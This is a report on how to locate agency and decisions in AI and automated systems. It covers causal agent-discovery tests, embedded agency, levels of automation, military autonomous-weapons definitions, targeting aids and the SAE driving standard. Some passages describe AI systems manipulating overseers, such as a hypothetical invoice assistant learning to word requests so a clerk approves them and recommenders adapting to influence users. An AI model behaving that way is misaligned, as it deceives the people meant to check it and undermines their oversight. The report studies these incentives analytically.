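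2. She cuts the choice off from its effects, so that the mouse lands in the same place whatever it does. If the decision rule stops responding, it had been responding for the sake of the consequences.
3. She makes the cheese independent of the mouse's position. The mouse then stops responding to the ice, so its position mattered to it only as a means of getting cheese.

A variable is a decision if its mechanism responds in this way. The agent's utility is whatever that mechanism responds to for its own sake.

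We can apply the test to the robot if we give it a controller that can learn. If we change the reward so that the robot earns 1 for staying and nothing for advancing, the controller will command "stay" after enough trials, but the gear will still spoil a tenth of any "forward" commands that reach it. The command is therefore the decision, and the gear is part of the environment. This conclusion agrees with Sutton and Barto's rule and rests on an experiment.

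But this answer holds only if the experimenter lists the command as a variable. If the experimenter records only movements and positions, the procedure will label the movement as the decision, because the movement goes from 90% "forward" to 0% when the reward changes. That puts the gear back inside the agent. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that, in general, if a model leaves out a decision, the procedure labels its direct effects as decisions instead.

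The original controller, which sends "forward" whatever happens, fails the test, and so does the gear, so neither description of that robot contains an agent. An ordinary thermostat also fails, because once installed it would not adapt if someone changed the heater so that it cooled the room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent. Kenton and colleagues say that, for the same reason, a policy produced by reinforcement learning is in general not an agent once training has stopped, although the training process is.

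This result complicates the question of whether the part that decides is the agent, because the part that decides today may be a frozen product of an agent that was active last year. The result makes sense as an account of where simple systems get their goals. It is harder to apply to a language model, which may choose differently, without being retrained, when given a description of how a tool now works. Whether that counts as a change of policy depends on whether we treat the description as part of the mechanism or as another observation.

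The test also has strict requirements. Kenton and colleagues prove that it gives correct answers only under certain assumptions, including that every agent maximises expected utility in every situation, breaks ties consistently and can respond to the experimenter's changes. The experimenter must be able to set each mechanism to any deterministic rule, and measuring a decision rule exactly would take infinitely many trials. The test is most realistic in software simulations, where experiments are easy to repeat. It would be impractical to alter a working bank hundreds of times to see how its payment software adapts.

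Another assumption is that agents do not share goals. If a robot assists a person and both pursue the person's utility, the procedure assigns all their decisions to a single agent. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an error that future work should correct.

The decision component may itself contain more than one agent. In an "actor-critic" design, one part of the program, the critic, predicts the reward of each action, and another, the actor, picks whatever the critic rates highest. The test identifies both as agents, because the critic's objective is accurate predictions and the actor's is high ratings. A model with fewer variables shows only one agent, and Kenton and colleagues accept both models as accurate. They reject a diagram that shows the critic as the only agent and the actor as a mechanism, because someone analysing it would wrongly conclude that the system is not trying to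 influence its reward.

They find a similar danger in a proposal to make content recommendation safer by rewarding a system for the clicks that a model of the user predicts instead of real clicks. This was meant to remove the system's incentive to push people towards more extreme views. But engineers commonly build such a model from past clicks. When they do, a change in how people react to recommendations changes the model, which changes what the system learns to recommend. The system is then adapting to its own influence on people, which on this account means that it is trying to influence them.

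Kenton and colleagues also consider a system whose actions a human can override. The human sits between the decision and the outcome, where the gear was. A system that knows how the overriding works will generally do better if it takes this into account, so a human who is placed in the environment becomes another part of it that the system adapts to. For example, if a firm trained its invoice assistant on the number of payments that go through, the assistant might well learn which requests the clerk tends to approve and word the others to look like them.

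### Does every test need a reference frame?

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, by David Abel and colleagues (2025), generalises the problem with the list of variables. Its main claim is that any measurement of a system's agency must be relative to a reference frame, meaning a set of prior commitments about what to count. To support this, the paper looks for a hidden choice in each of four conditions for agency, drawn largely from Barandiaran and colleagues' criteria.

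The first condition is that the system has a boundary. In Niels Bohr's example, a stick may or may not count as part of the person holding it, depending on how the person uses it. The second condition is that the system is the source of its own actions. For this condition, Abel and colleagues rely on Kenton and colleagues' admission that the causal test can find an agent with one set of variables and miss it with another.

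The third condition is a goal. Any system with outputs behaves as if it had one. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° may have the goal of doing so, and a rock may have the goal of appearing to be a rock. Results on inferring rewards from behaviour make the same point more formally, since a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour. To dismiss such goals we need a further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations. The last condition is that the system adapts to its inputs. A policy that responds differently to different states is adaptive if any change of output counts, but not if we regard it as one fixed function that always gives the same output for the same input.

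Abel and colleagues conclude that agency also depends on the frame, since it consists of the last three conditions once someone has chosen a boundary. They describe their argument as philosophical and offer neither a formal definition of a frame nor a proof.

I expect most people to accept the point about boundaries, which is also the least worrying one. A person holding a stick weighs more than the same person without it, but we don't conclude from this that weight is a matter of perspective. We only have to say what we are weighing. Abel and colleagues anticipate this reply and say that their case does not rest on the boundary alone.

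The argument about goals mixes two problems. The first is that behaviour in a single setting is consistent with many goals, though experiments can eliminate some of them. If the broken thermostat still sets the room to 20° when that defeats every purpose anyone has proposed for it, that is evidence against those proposals. The second is that which goal we attribute depends on the frame. Experiments reduce this dependence but don't remove it, because they still need a choice of variables.

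The word "arbitrary" is the weakest part of the argument. A verdict needs a frame, but this doesn't make all frames equally good. Kenton and colleagues give sensible advice on choosing variables, such as making sure it is clear how to measure and change each one. Abel and colleagues leave open which principles for selecting a frame are defensible, and suggest that one might judge frames by how well they predict and explain. If such a principle works, the choice of frame is not arbitrary.

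Even so, verdicts may not vary much. The controller that always commands "forward" does not adapt to its inputs by either of the two standards above. Moving the gear inside the agent makes the output vary, but only at random. A system that fails one condition is not an agent, so this robot is not an agent in any frame considered so far. Abel and colleagues cite a theorem that any policy is adaptive by some standard, but the existence of a standard is no reason to use it. In physics, speed depends on the frame, but physicists can convert a speed from one frame to another and know which quantities stay the same. The gear example has one such quantity, the distribution over outcomes. A theory of agency would need many more before the comparison with physics was informative.

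Much can still depend on the frame, as a measure proposed in *From Prediction to Self* (2026) shows. The paper describes a small neural system that predicts the same signal twice, once using its own latest action and once without it. The gap between the two predictions is its "agency gain". A constant action produces no gain, because the prediction made without the action can still account for its effect. When the researchers trained the policy directly to increase the gain, the action became constant and the gain fell to zero. In five runs with different random seeds, the gain lasted only when the system compared four candidate actions at each step and took the one for which the two predictions differed most.

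If the gear counts as part of the environment, the robot's action is always "forward" and its agency gain is zero. If the gear counts as part of the agent, the action varies, and knowing it lets one predict the robot's progress perfectly. Without knowing the action, the best guess is 0.9 squares, with an average squared error of 0.09, so the agency gain is 0.09. A gear that misfires half the time would raise the gain to 0.25. Since nobody thinks a worse gear gives a robot more agency, the measure works only if somebody has already drawn the boundary between agent and environment sensibly.

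The opposite reply is that observers should not choose the boundary. Like Barandiaran and colleagues, the 2026 formalisation of self-determining agency holds that an agent has to define its own identity. If they are right, living cells may have their own frame. The robot's boundary would still be unsettled, because nothing about the robot determines whether the gear belongs to it.

### When the decision component is part of its own world

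The gear, the ice and the clerk all come after the decision. Wherever the boundary between agent and environment is drawn, the reinforcement learning loop still assumes that one exists and that everything crosses it as an action, a state or a reward. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) object to that assumption in *Embedded Agency*. Their argument goes back to *Embedded Agents* (2018), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where both worked.

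Demski and Garrabrant imagine two agents, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game. He sees it only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, and nothing in the game can touch his brain. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world and made of the same material, and her actions can alter her. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei "dualistic" and say that our best theories of rational action describe only them.

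The first thing to break is the separation between the policy and the environment. Suppose the robot's motor heats the circuit board that runs its controller, and the heat sometimes corrupts the program. Write θ for the program in memory. The loop now looks like this:

a ~ π_θ(a | s)

(s′, θ′) ~ p(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

The first line means that the current program selects the action. The second means that the action helps determine the program at the next step. We can keep the original form by counting the program as part of the state, but then the agent is only a fixed instruction to run whatever program is in memory, and that instruction selects nothing by itself. Sutton and Barto's rule, taken literally, also empties the agent, because a controller cannot change its own circuits arbitrarily and so they too would count as part of the environment.

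A second problem concerns actions that the agent doesn't take. The standard recipe for a rational choice is

arg max f(a)

which means: take the action a with the highest score f(a). This needs a function that gives a score to every action. Alexei has one, because the game turns any sequence of button presses into a sequence of pictures. Emmy has only the world, in which she will in fact take one action. If she knows herself well enough to be certain that she won't take an action A, then the probability of an outcome B given A is

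P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A) = 0/0

The robot has the same difficulty on a small scale. It always commands "forward", so no record of its behaviour contains the result of commanding "stay". A textbook model still includes the probability of that result because whoever wrote it supplied the number from outside, but Emmy has no one outside to do this for her.

In Demski and Garrabrant's "five-and-ten problem", an agent trying to get as much money as possible can take $5 or $10, and it ends up taking the $5. It knows its own program, which searches for a proof that taking the $5 leads to more money than taking the $10. If it finds one, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Consider the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0". If the agent proved this, it would take the $5. The first half would then be true, and so would the second, because in logic an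 "if" statement with a false first part counts as true. So a proof of the statement would make it true. By Löb's theorem, if one can prove that a proof of a statement would make it true, one can prove the statement itself. Given enough time, the agent finds that proof and takes the $5.

Another difficulty is that an agent inside the world is smaller than the world, so it cannot hold an exact model of it. AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a learning agent, avoids this problem by considering every environment that a computer could simulate, but no computer could run AIXI. It is also unclear whether, when two robots with the same program and experiences face the same choice, one should reason as though it were deciding for both. Demski and Garrabrant point out that the answer depends on where you draw the boundary around "yourself".

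In practice, the corrupted controller is a more pressing problem than the five-and-ten problem. The five-and-ten agent chooses by formal proof about its own source code, which systems trained by reinforcement learning usually don't do. A learner that sometimes tries actions at random also avoids the division by zero, although it then won't always take the action it judges best. The corrupted controller is much closer to everyday engineering, because any program that can write to a file it later takes instructions from is in the same position. A test of such a program's decision component today may not hold next week.

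Garrabrant later tried to derive the boundary from something more basic. *ACI#6*, a forum post on models of this kind, says that his Cartesian Frames obtain an agent's inputs and outputs from its ability to choose freely among the possible ways it could be. It adds that choosing is still one of the key concepts. For the robot on its track, we would have to decide whether advancing at every step is among the ways it could be, which depends on whether we allow for a new gear or hold the old one fixed.

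## Decision aids and weapons: the machine selects, a person acts

A clerk who approves payments stands between the machine's choice and its effect, as the worn gear did in the robot. Many organisations deliberately put a person in that position. For example, a hospital system recommends a drug and a doctor prescribes it, or a drone marks a vehicle and an operator gives the order to fire. Whether the person still makes the decision, as defenders of these arrangements often say, depends on how much of the choice the system has already made.

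### From one scale to four stages

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed a scale for dividing a task between a person and a computer. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, give it in roughly this form:

1. The computer offers no help.
2. It offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
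5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts.
7. It acts, and then always tells the person.
8. It acts, and tells the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and tells the person only if it decides to.
10. It decides everything and ignores the person.

The invoice assistant is at level 5 when a clerk must approve each payment. Without the clerk it is at about level 8, since the bookkeeper has to look to see what it paid. From level 3 to level 4, the person loses most of her choice, because she can only accept or reject a single suggestion. From level 4 to level 5, she loses only the task of carrying out the suggestion. A person can therefore carry out the final act and still have little say in what it is.

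The scale became very popular, and Sheridan later said he was surprised at how seriously people took it. But a single number doesn't show which part of a task the machine has taken over. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore divided automation into four stages, which a hospital system can illustrate:

1. Information acquisition: the system monitors a patient and draws attention to abnormal symptoms.
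2. Information analysis: it combines the symptoms into a diagnosis.
3. Decision selection: it picks or recommends a treatment.
4. Action implementation: it gives the treatment, for example through an infusion pump.

Each stage can have its own level of automation. One hospital might fully automate diagnosis and leave treatment to a doctor, while another might have a doctor make the diagnosis and software choose the treatment based on it. Neither hospital can be called more automated overall, because nobody has a common unit for comparing a high level at an early stage with a low level at a late one.

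The third stage is closest to what this report calls the decision component, but the earlier stages can also determine the outcome. If the software reports one diagnosis, and that diagnosis has one accepted treatment, the doctor has little left to decide. The harness that dropped every invoice above £10,000 before it reached the model influenced the outcome in the same way.

### When the machine starts to choose

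Experiments give some idea of what happens to people as the machine takes over more. Jamieson and Skraaning discuss a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. The meta-analysis ranked the conditions within each experiment by how automated they were and by how well people performed. It then measured how closely the two rankings agreed using Kendall's tau, which is +1 if they match perfectly and −1 if they are exactly opposite.

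| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average tau with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on the main task while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance on the main task after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation was associated with better routine work and worse recovery. The results for workload and awareness were in the expected direction, but the evidence was weak. The workload result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the awareness result only just met it.

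In six experiments where automation went from analysing information to selecting an action, the tau for routine performance rose to +0.68 and the tau for performance after a breakdown fell to −0.90. The proposed explanation is that people keep track of what is going on when they choose actions themselves, and lose track when the machine chooses for them. If that is right, a person left with only the last stage, action implementation, is likely to lose track too.

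The −0.90 is little more than a strong hint, however, because only two of the six experiments appear to have measured performance after a breakdown. The method also uses ranks, which show the direction of an effect but not its size, and most of the participants were students. More basically, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that experiments on levels of automation can be used to deduce how people will perform in complex systems, which they think differ in kind from simple ones and are essentially unpredictable.

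*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) compared pilots working manually, with full automation, and with partial automation, in which the computer located and identified the target and the pilot controlled weapon release. Tracking error was highest in the manual condition. In a monitoring task, pilots responded faster with partial automation than with full automation. The paper concludes that pilots should keep control of the final release.

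That is good evidence that a pilot with something to do stays more alert, but weaker evidence that her decision checks the computer's. Quick responses in a monitoring task don't show that she would notice if the computer had identified the wrong target. The breakdowns in the meta-analysis have a similar limitation, because people know they must take over when automation stops, whereas a wrong recommendation looks just like a right one.

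### A directive that turns on selection

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) calls a weapon system autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets without further operator input. Autonomy here means independence from supervision in these two functions, whether or not the system sets its own goals. According to Human Rights Watch (2023), the definition is unchanged from the directive's first version in 2012.

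A weapon still counts as autonomous if an operator can watch it and stop it, and the directive calls this an operator-supervised autonomous weapon system. A semi-autonomous weapon system is meant to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It may search for potential targets, track and identify them, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, and control when it fires.

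The directive therefore classifies a weapon by whether a person selects the target, not by whether a person triggers the strike. A missile that locks on after launch finds and strikes its target without further human action, yet it is semi-autonomous if the operator selected the target and the launch procedure makes it likely that the missile will detect nothing else.

Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are some supervised weapons that defend bases and vehicles against incoming attacks. Any substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms, targets or intended surroundings requires a new review. This is sensible because a new list of targets changes the risk a weapon poses, even if its decision component stays the same.

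The directive does not ban any of these weapons, but it requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* said that the 2012 version did not ban them and that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in the department's policy. An official told Breaking Defense (2023) that the revised version does not prohibit any particular weapon system either.

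In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the text within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline fell in early September, and it is unclear whether the department has issued the new version, so the definitions here are from the 2023 version.

### What a weapon can do and what its users let it do

The first of the two main definitions concerns what a weapon *can* do, and the second concerns what its makers or users *intend* it to do, so the two seem to overlap. A drone that can select targets, but that its users intend to send only against targets an operator has selected, seems to meet both.

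Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, an analysis from July 2026, describes the defence company Anduril's Altius drones, which can recognise and track targets and coordinate in a swarm. Anduril has marketed them as having an operator "on the loop", who supervises and can intervene. But in a 2023 interview, its chief executive said that once the drone has found a potential target, the operator must make the final decision. The table adds two other weapons for comparison.

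| Weapon | What the machine does | What a person does | Category in the directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile that locks on after launch | Finds the target and homes in on it | Selects the target and launches | Semi-autonomous |
| Altius, as the chief executive described its use | Finds and tracks a potential target | Decides whether to engage it | Semi-autonomous |
| Altius, as marketed | Can carry out the whole mission | Supervises and can intervene | Operator-supervised autonomous |
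| Israel's Harpy drone, in use since the early 1990s | Detects, attacks and destroys enemy radar emitters | Launches it | Arguably autonomous |

The two Altius rows may describe the same aircraft with the same software. They differ in independence from supervision, but the decision component is the same, and perhaps everything else is too. An inspector could not tell which row the drone belonged to by taking it apart. She would have to read the operating procedures, and she might reasonably ask how hard it would be to switch from one set to the other during a war.

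It is also unclear how much an operator has to specify for her choice to count as selecting. Under the directive, "a particular formation of enemy tanks" counts as a specific target group, but a model of tank does not. An article in Just Security gives the hypothetical case of a commander who sends a drone swarm against a formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. If the drones now search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, the commander chose the group, but software decides which vehicles were in it. The directive does not settle whether such a weapon is semi-autonomous, but that label seems generous because the selection that matters happens after the tanks disperse.

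### Aids that name the target

The software in a targeting aid picks out a target, and a person approves the strike or carries it out. A homing missile divides the work the other way round.

Suppose a headquarters uses a program that scans drone video and marks vehicles as enemy rocket launchers. An analyst looks at each marked vehicle and approves or rejects it, and a gun crew then fires ordinary shells at the approved ones. In the four-stage model, the program does nearly all of the acquisition and analysis and much of the selection, and people do the rest. If we treat the program and the guns as one weapon system, it is semi-autonomous, because the directive allows software to point out potential targets as long as an operator keeps control over the decision to select them.

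The directive might not cover a program that only proposes targets. It excludes unguided munitions and systems that are not weapon systems, so the outcome depends on how broadly one reads "weapon system". On a narrow reading, the rules cover a missile that homes in on one tank but not a program that proposes every target in a campaign. Just Security warns that autonomy may stop being located mainly in the individual weapon. It writes that AI in the war in Iran is already automating or advising on steps before and after weapons are aimed and fired.

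### Who decides when a person fires

The defence of targeting aids is simple: the software only recommends, a person fires, and so a person decides.

The argument is right that, by Davidson's test, an operator who fires at a marked vehicle is the agent of the strike, like the clerk who paid the forged invoice. But she can be the agent of the strike without having chosen the target. If the vehicle turns out to be an ambulance, she intentionally struck the vehicle on the screen but did not intentionally strike an ambulance. The choice of target was supposed to settle whether the vehicle was an ambulance.

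How much she contributes can be put in numbers. Let r(x) be the probability that the aid recommends target x, and a(x) the probability that the analyst approves x once the aid has recommended it. If nothing else leads to a strike:

P(strike x) = r(x) × a(x)

This has the same form as the calculation for the worn gear. Suppose the aid recommends 100 targets, 90 of them right and 10 wrong, and consider three analysts.

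| Analyst | Strikes | Wrong strikes | Share that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Rejects one in ten at random | 90 | 9 on average | 10% |
| Rejects 8 of the 10 wrong targets and 5 of the 90 right ones | 87 | 2 | 2.3% |

Removing the first analyst would change nothing. The second reduces the number of strikes but not the share that is wrong, so rejecting recommendations at random at the same rate would have the same effect. Only the third exercises judgement, because her probability of approval, a(x), is lower when the target is wrong. All three perform the same final act, though, and a rejection rate of about a tenth would hardly distinguish the second from the third. An army that wants to show that its analysts decide should test them with recommendations it knows are wrong.

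Even the third analyst can only remove vehicles from those the aid has marked, not add any. If the aid never marks a certain launcher, r(x) is zero and her judgement of it makes no difference. She also has no say in which vehicles come up for approval, or in what order.

Even if all this is true, the best defence of targeting aids is that decisions have always worked this way. Long before software proposed targets, commanders approved targets that their staff proposed, and nobody concluded that the staff had decided. On this view, the person who makes the final choice decides if she has enough time, enough information and real authority to refuse. This is a good defence, but each of these conditions can fail.

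Time is the easiest condition to check. An analyst who needs ten minutes to examine a target can examine 48 in an eight-hour shift. If the aid sends her 200, she has less than two and a half minutes for each, and the army has to hire more analysts, strike fewer targets or accept worse checks. An aid sold mainly for its speed puts constant pressure on analysts to spend less time on each target.

To check the aid's selection, a person needs information from another source. If the program mistakes a van for a launcher because of the van's outline, an analyst who sees the same outline with a red box around it will probably make the same mistake. Another camera, or a report from someone on the ground, could give her a reason to disagree.

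An analyst's authority over a strike depends partly on what happens if she does nothing. At level 5 of the old scale, the strike needs her approval, so she can withhold it if she is unsure. At level 6, the strike goes ahead unless she vetoes it in time, so she has to act on her doubts before the deadline. Her authority also depends on whether her superiors treat a rejection as a normal part of the job or as a delay she has to explain.

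The Department of Defense's directive calls for interfaces that trained operators can readily understand, clear feedback on the status of the system, and technology that the relevant personnel can audit and explain. Its policy section sets no minimum time for a decision, and "appropriate levels" of judgement has no formal definition. According to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level varies with the situation. That reasoning is persuasive for a ship under missile attack, which would sink before a ten-minute check was finished. It is much less persuasive for a list of buildings to strike next week, because the military could set a minimum time for reviewing it.

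### "Agentic AI" in a headquarters

Targeting is one of many staff tasks, and companies now offer armed forces software, called "agentic AI", that plans and carries out several steps by itself. In *Lost in Definition*, Atalan, Reynolds and Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compare how technology companies and consultancies define an AI agent. They check the definitions for seven features, including memory, planning, learning and the use of a language model. Autonomy is the only feature that all the definitions share, but the companies disagree about what counts as autonomy. IBM and OpenAI exclude chatbots, while McKinsey appears to treat a customer-service chatbot as a rudimentary agent.

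If a military contract asks only for "agentic capabilities", one vendor can meet the requirement with a chatbot and another with a program that has the power to start an operation, so testers don't know which tests to apply.

CSIS traces part of the confusion to three ideas of where agency lies: in the model, in a machine's physical interaction with its surroundings, or in the relations between technology, people and institutions. It prefers the third for defence, which would lead a buyer to ask where a system fits into a workflow, what it may start without approval, who is accountable for its actions and which human routines it disrupts. The answers to the first two questions would differ between the two Altius rows, and those questions would also cover the headquarters program, whether or not it counts as a weapon.

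CSIS gives the example of a planning assistant that shortens debate among staff officers and leaves them unsure whether they or the software are responsible for a bad plan. No permissions have changed, and people still sign every order. The case is hypothetical, so it shows what to look for but not how often it happens. CSIS also wants studies of how such systems affect the quality and speed of decisions. These would be more useful than another definition because they could show whether a staff that approves plans is more like the first analyst or the third.

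The relational view places agency in the whole arrangement. Taken too far, it can lead people to blame the arrangement for a fault in one part. A program that mistakes vans for launchers needs better training data, however well the staff work together. CSIS allows for this because its scheme still includes testing the model and certifying the machine.

### The dispute over "fully autonomous weapons"

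In 2026 these definitions became the subject of a court case. Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, refused to remove restrictions on using its technology for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. In March the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal judge in San Francisco struck down a parallel designation in August and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the March designation 2–1 (*US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic*, Reuters, in The Straits Times).

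Anthropic argues that AI is not yet reliable enough to use safely in autonomous weapons. The majority accepted as reasonable the Pentagon's worry that an overly restricted model might shut down unexpectedly and cause an important operation to fail. Both arguments concern reliability, since a model can fail by acting wrongly or by not acting.

Neither argument makes clear which weapons are at issue. Reuters writes of "autonomous weapons", and Just Security says the February stage of the dispute concerned "fully autonomous weapons", a term that is not in the directive's glossary. The term could mean every weapon that the directive calls autonomous, or only those that no operator supervises. On either reading, a ban would still allow a language model to rank targets for an analyst to approve, because the directive would class that arrangement as semi-autonomous at most. But Anthropic's stated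 worry about reliability applies there too, unless the analyst has the time and information to catch the model's mistakes.

The dispute is also about who may refuse. A supplier whose model declines certain tasks has a kind of veto, like the clerk who can reject a payment. The White House memorandum is meant to remove that veto. It directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that the armed forces depend on, or materially alter it without the government's knowledge and approval, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. Nguyen and Horowitz note in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the memorandum places accountability for military use of AI in the chain of command rather than with outside regulators. If the supplier is not allowed to refuse, the operators and commanders who use the system are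 left to catch its mistakes, so their time, information and authority matter more.

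## The driving-automation standard that rejects the word "autonomous"

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually called J3016, is the most widely cited vocabulary for automated cars. It rejects the word "autonomous", which the Department of Defense kept and defined. SAE, formerly the Society of Automotive Engineers, first issued J3016 in January 2014 and revised it in April 2021 with ISO, the international standards body. SAE listed no later edition in March 2026. J3016 is voluntary and sets no safety requirements.

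### What counts as driving

SAE divides driving into three kinds of effort. Strategic effort covers whether, when and where to go. Tactical effort covers choices made on the road, such as when to overtake and how fast to travel, and operational effort covers split-second corrections to the steering or brakes. The "dynamic driving task" consists of the tactical and operational parts, which SAE breaks into six subtasks:

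1. Steering.
2. Accelerating and braking.
3. Watching the road: detecting and classifying objects and events, and preparing a response.
4. Carrying out the response.
5. Planning manoeuvres.
6. Making the vehicle noticeable with lights, horn and signals.

The task excludes choosing the destination, so a car that performs all six subtasks still gets its goal from someone else. In a driverless taxi fleet, software may also pick the destinations, but SAE treats this as serving purposes defined by the fleet's dispatcher.

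An automated driving system, or ADS, is the hardware and software that can together perform the whole driving task on a sustained basis. SAE's model treats the human user, the driving automation system (here, the ADS), and the rest of the vehicle as three separate actors. SAE acknowledges that the last two may share a processor or code, so it separates them by role, which may not match any physical boundary. The ADS is more than a decision component, because it both chooses when to steer and applies the steering.

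Each feature also has an operational design domain, the conditions in which its designers intend it to work (such as road type, weather, light, speed and the presence of lane markings). Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades, while a Level 3 feature for open roads in bad weather is much harder to build. SAE therefore warns against treating a higher level as better or more sophisticated.

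A system's domain is different from its reach, because the system may be able to act outside its domain. For example, a driver on a country lane can switch on a feature designed for motorways unless something prevents it.

### Who does what at Levels 2, 3 and 4

The levels run from 0, with no automation, to 5, which has no limited domain. The most important differences are between the middle three.

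| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | If the system fails or leaves its domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | System | Driver, with limited help from the system | Driver takes over |
| 3 | System | System | User takes over when asked |
| 4 | System | System | System brings the car to a safe stop |

A Level 3 feature driving in a motorway traffic jam may come upon a crash it cannot get round. It prompts the user to take over and keeps driving for at least several seconds, and the user then steers around the scene. A Level 4 taxi that develops a fault must respond without relying on a user to take over, for example by turning on its hazard lights, parking on the shoulder and calling for help.

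At Level 2 the driver has to notice problems without being prompted. Like the supervisor of a weapon, she can intervene at any time, but the car depends on her to do so. The Level 3 user need not watch the road but must be ready to drive at short notice, and the experiments on automation breakdowns suggest people may do this badly.

In effect, the levels grade independence from supervision. They reveal little about how the system chooses its actions and, unlike the four-stage model of automation, they don't give each stage its own level.

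### A level is a statement of intent

SAE writes that levels are "assigned, rather than measured", because no set of tests could conclusively establish a feature's level. The manufacturer normally assigns the level based on what it knows of the design, and users can tell from the level what role to expect. A Level 5 feature remains Level 5 even if it meets one road it cannot handle. A Level 3 user who falls asleep is still supposed to take over. A prototype designed for Level 4 remains Level 4 while a test driver supervises it, even though the people in the car are then doing much the same things as they would at Level 2.

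This rule is sensible for describing roles, since people still have a duty when they neglect it, but it is less useful to an outsider who wants to check the manufacturer's claim. The Altius drone raised the same difficulty, because its category depended on how its users meant to operate it. Some claims about levels can be challenged. For example, SAE says that a feature that occasionally relies on a remote person to take over is Level 3, not Level 4. But a regulator would need access to the company's operations to discover that the feature relies on such a person.

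### Why SAE dropped the word

Section 7.1.1 of the standard begins its case against "autonomous" with the word's history. Robotics and AI researchers had long used it for systems with the ability and authority to make decisions independently and self-sufficiently. People then extended it from a system's decision-making to everything the system does, until it meant the same as "automated".

SAE objects that the wider sense hides a system's dependence on others. A car might choose its own lane and speed but be unable to function without data about the road ahead from a remote server. SAE would call such a system "cooperative". A buyer who hears only that the car is autonomous has little reason to ask what happens when the connection drops.

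The second objection comes from law, where autonomy means the capacity for self-governance. SAE argues that even the most advanced driving systems lack this capacity because they operate on algorithms and obey their users' commands. In SAE Update's *Navigating the language of vehicle autonomy* (2022), SAE representative Nicols adds that "autonomous" suggests a vehicle with its own direction on what it wants to do.

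SAE's appeal to algorithms is weak, because Luck and d'Inverno's autonomous robot, which generates goals from its motivations, would run on algorithms too. Obedience is a better reason, since a car that goes where its user sends it doesn't set its own goals. But the obedience has limits. SAE allows a Level 4 system to delay handing over control if the driver asks for it in the middle of a tight bend, or in a fast convoy with small gaps between the cars. The designers chose this delay for safety, so it hardly amounts to self-government.

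The two objections also rely on different senses of the word. SAE accepts that a system may "indeed be autonomous" if it performs all its functions without outside help, then says that no current system is autonomous in the legal sense. Both statements can be true, but an expert committee needing both senses on one page is a fair argument for using another word.

SAE also found that some people reserve "autonomous" for Level 5 and others apply it to every level, while some US state laws use it for roughly Level 3 and above. The word could therefore describe a car whose driver must watch the road at every moment or one that carries only passengers. "Self-driving" is no clearer, since SAE lists three uses of it: that no driver is present, that no user is performing the driving task, or that a system is performing any part of that task, as adaptive cruise control does.

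### "Autonomous vehicle" and "control"

SAE also advises against "autonomous vehicle", and even "automated vehicle", because engineers automate the driving, not the vehicle. One car might offer Level 1 cruise control, Level 2 motorway assistance, a Level 3 traffic-jam feature and Level 4 valet parking, partly on the same hardware. The level that applies at any moment depends on which feature is in use. SAE therefore recommends "Level 3 ADS-equipped vehicle" for a car that has a Level 3 automated driving system and "Level 3 ADS-operated vehicle" for one that the system is driving.

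The warning about "control" matters more for accountability. Engineers use the word for feedback loops, while lawyers distinguish "actual physical control" from "ability to control". Saying that a driver "does not have control" could mean that she is not steering, or could wrongly suggest that she has lost all authority over the car. SAE prefers to state who performs which part of the driving task. It asks writers who must use "control" to describe the system's goals, inputs, processes and outputs, and the authority of the people and computers involved.

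For example, the firm can revoke the invoice assistant's permissions, and in that sense controls it, but nobody at the firm controls which invoice it pays next.

### Did the reform work?

SAE has advised against the word "autonomous" since the first edition of its standard, but SAE Update acknowledged that the public quickly adopted it anyway. In the same article, Niedermeyer of PAVE, a group that explains vehicle automation to the public, thought outsiders could easily ask why "nerds" were quibbling over words that sounded the same.

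SAE's own publicity was not consistent either. Shuttleworth (2019), in *SAE Standards News*, described Level 5 as "full vehicle autonomy" in an item about a chart meant to make the standard clearer to consumers. CleanTechnica covered the release of the 2021 edition under the headline *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021), although the article explained that Levels 0 to 2 are not autonomous.

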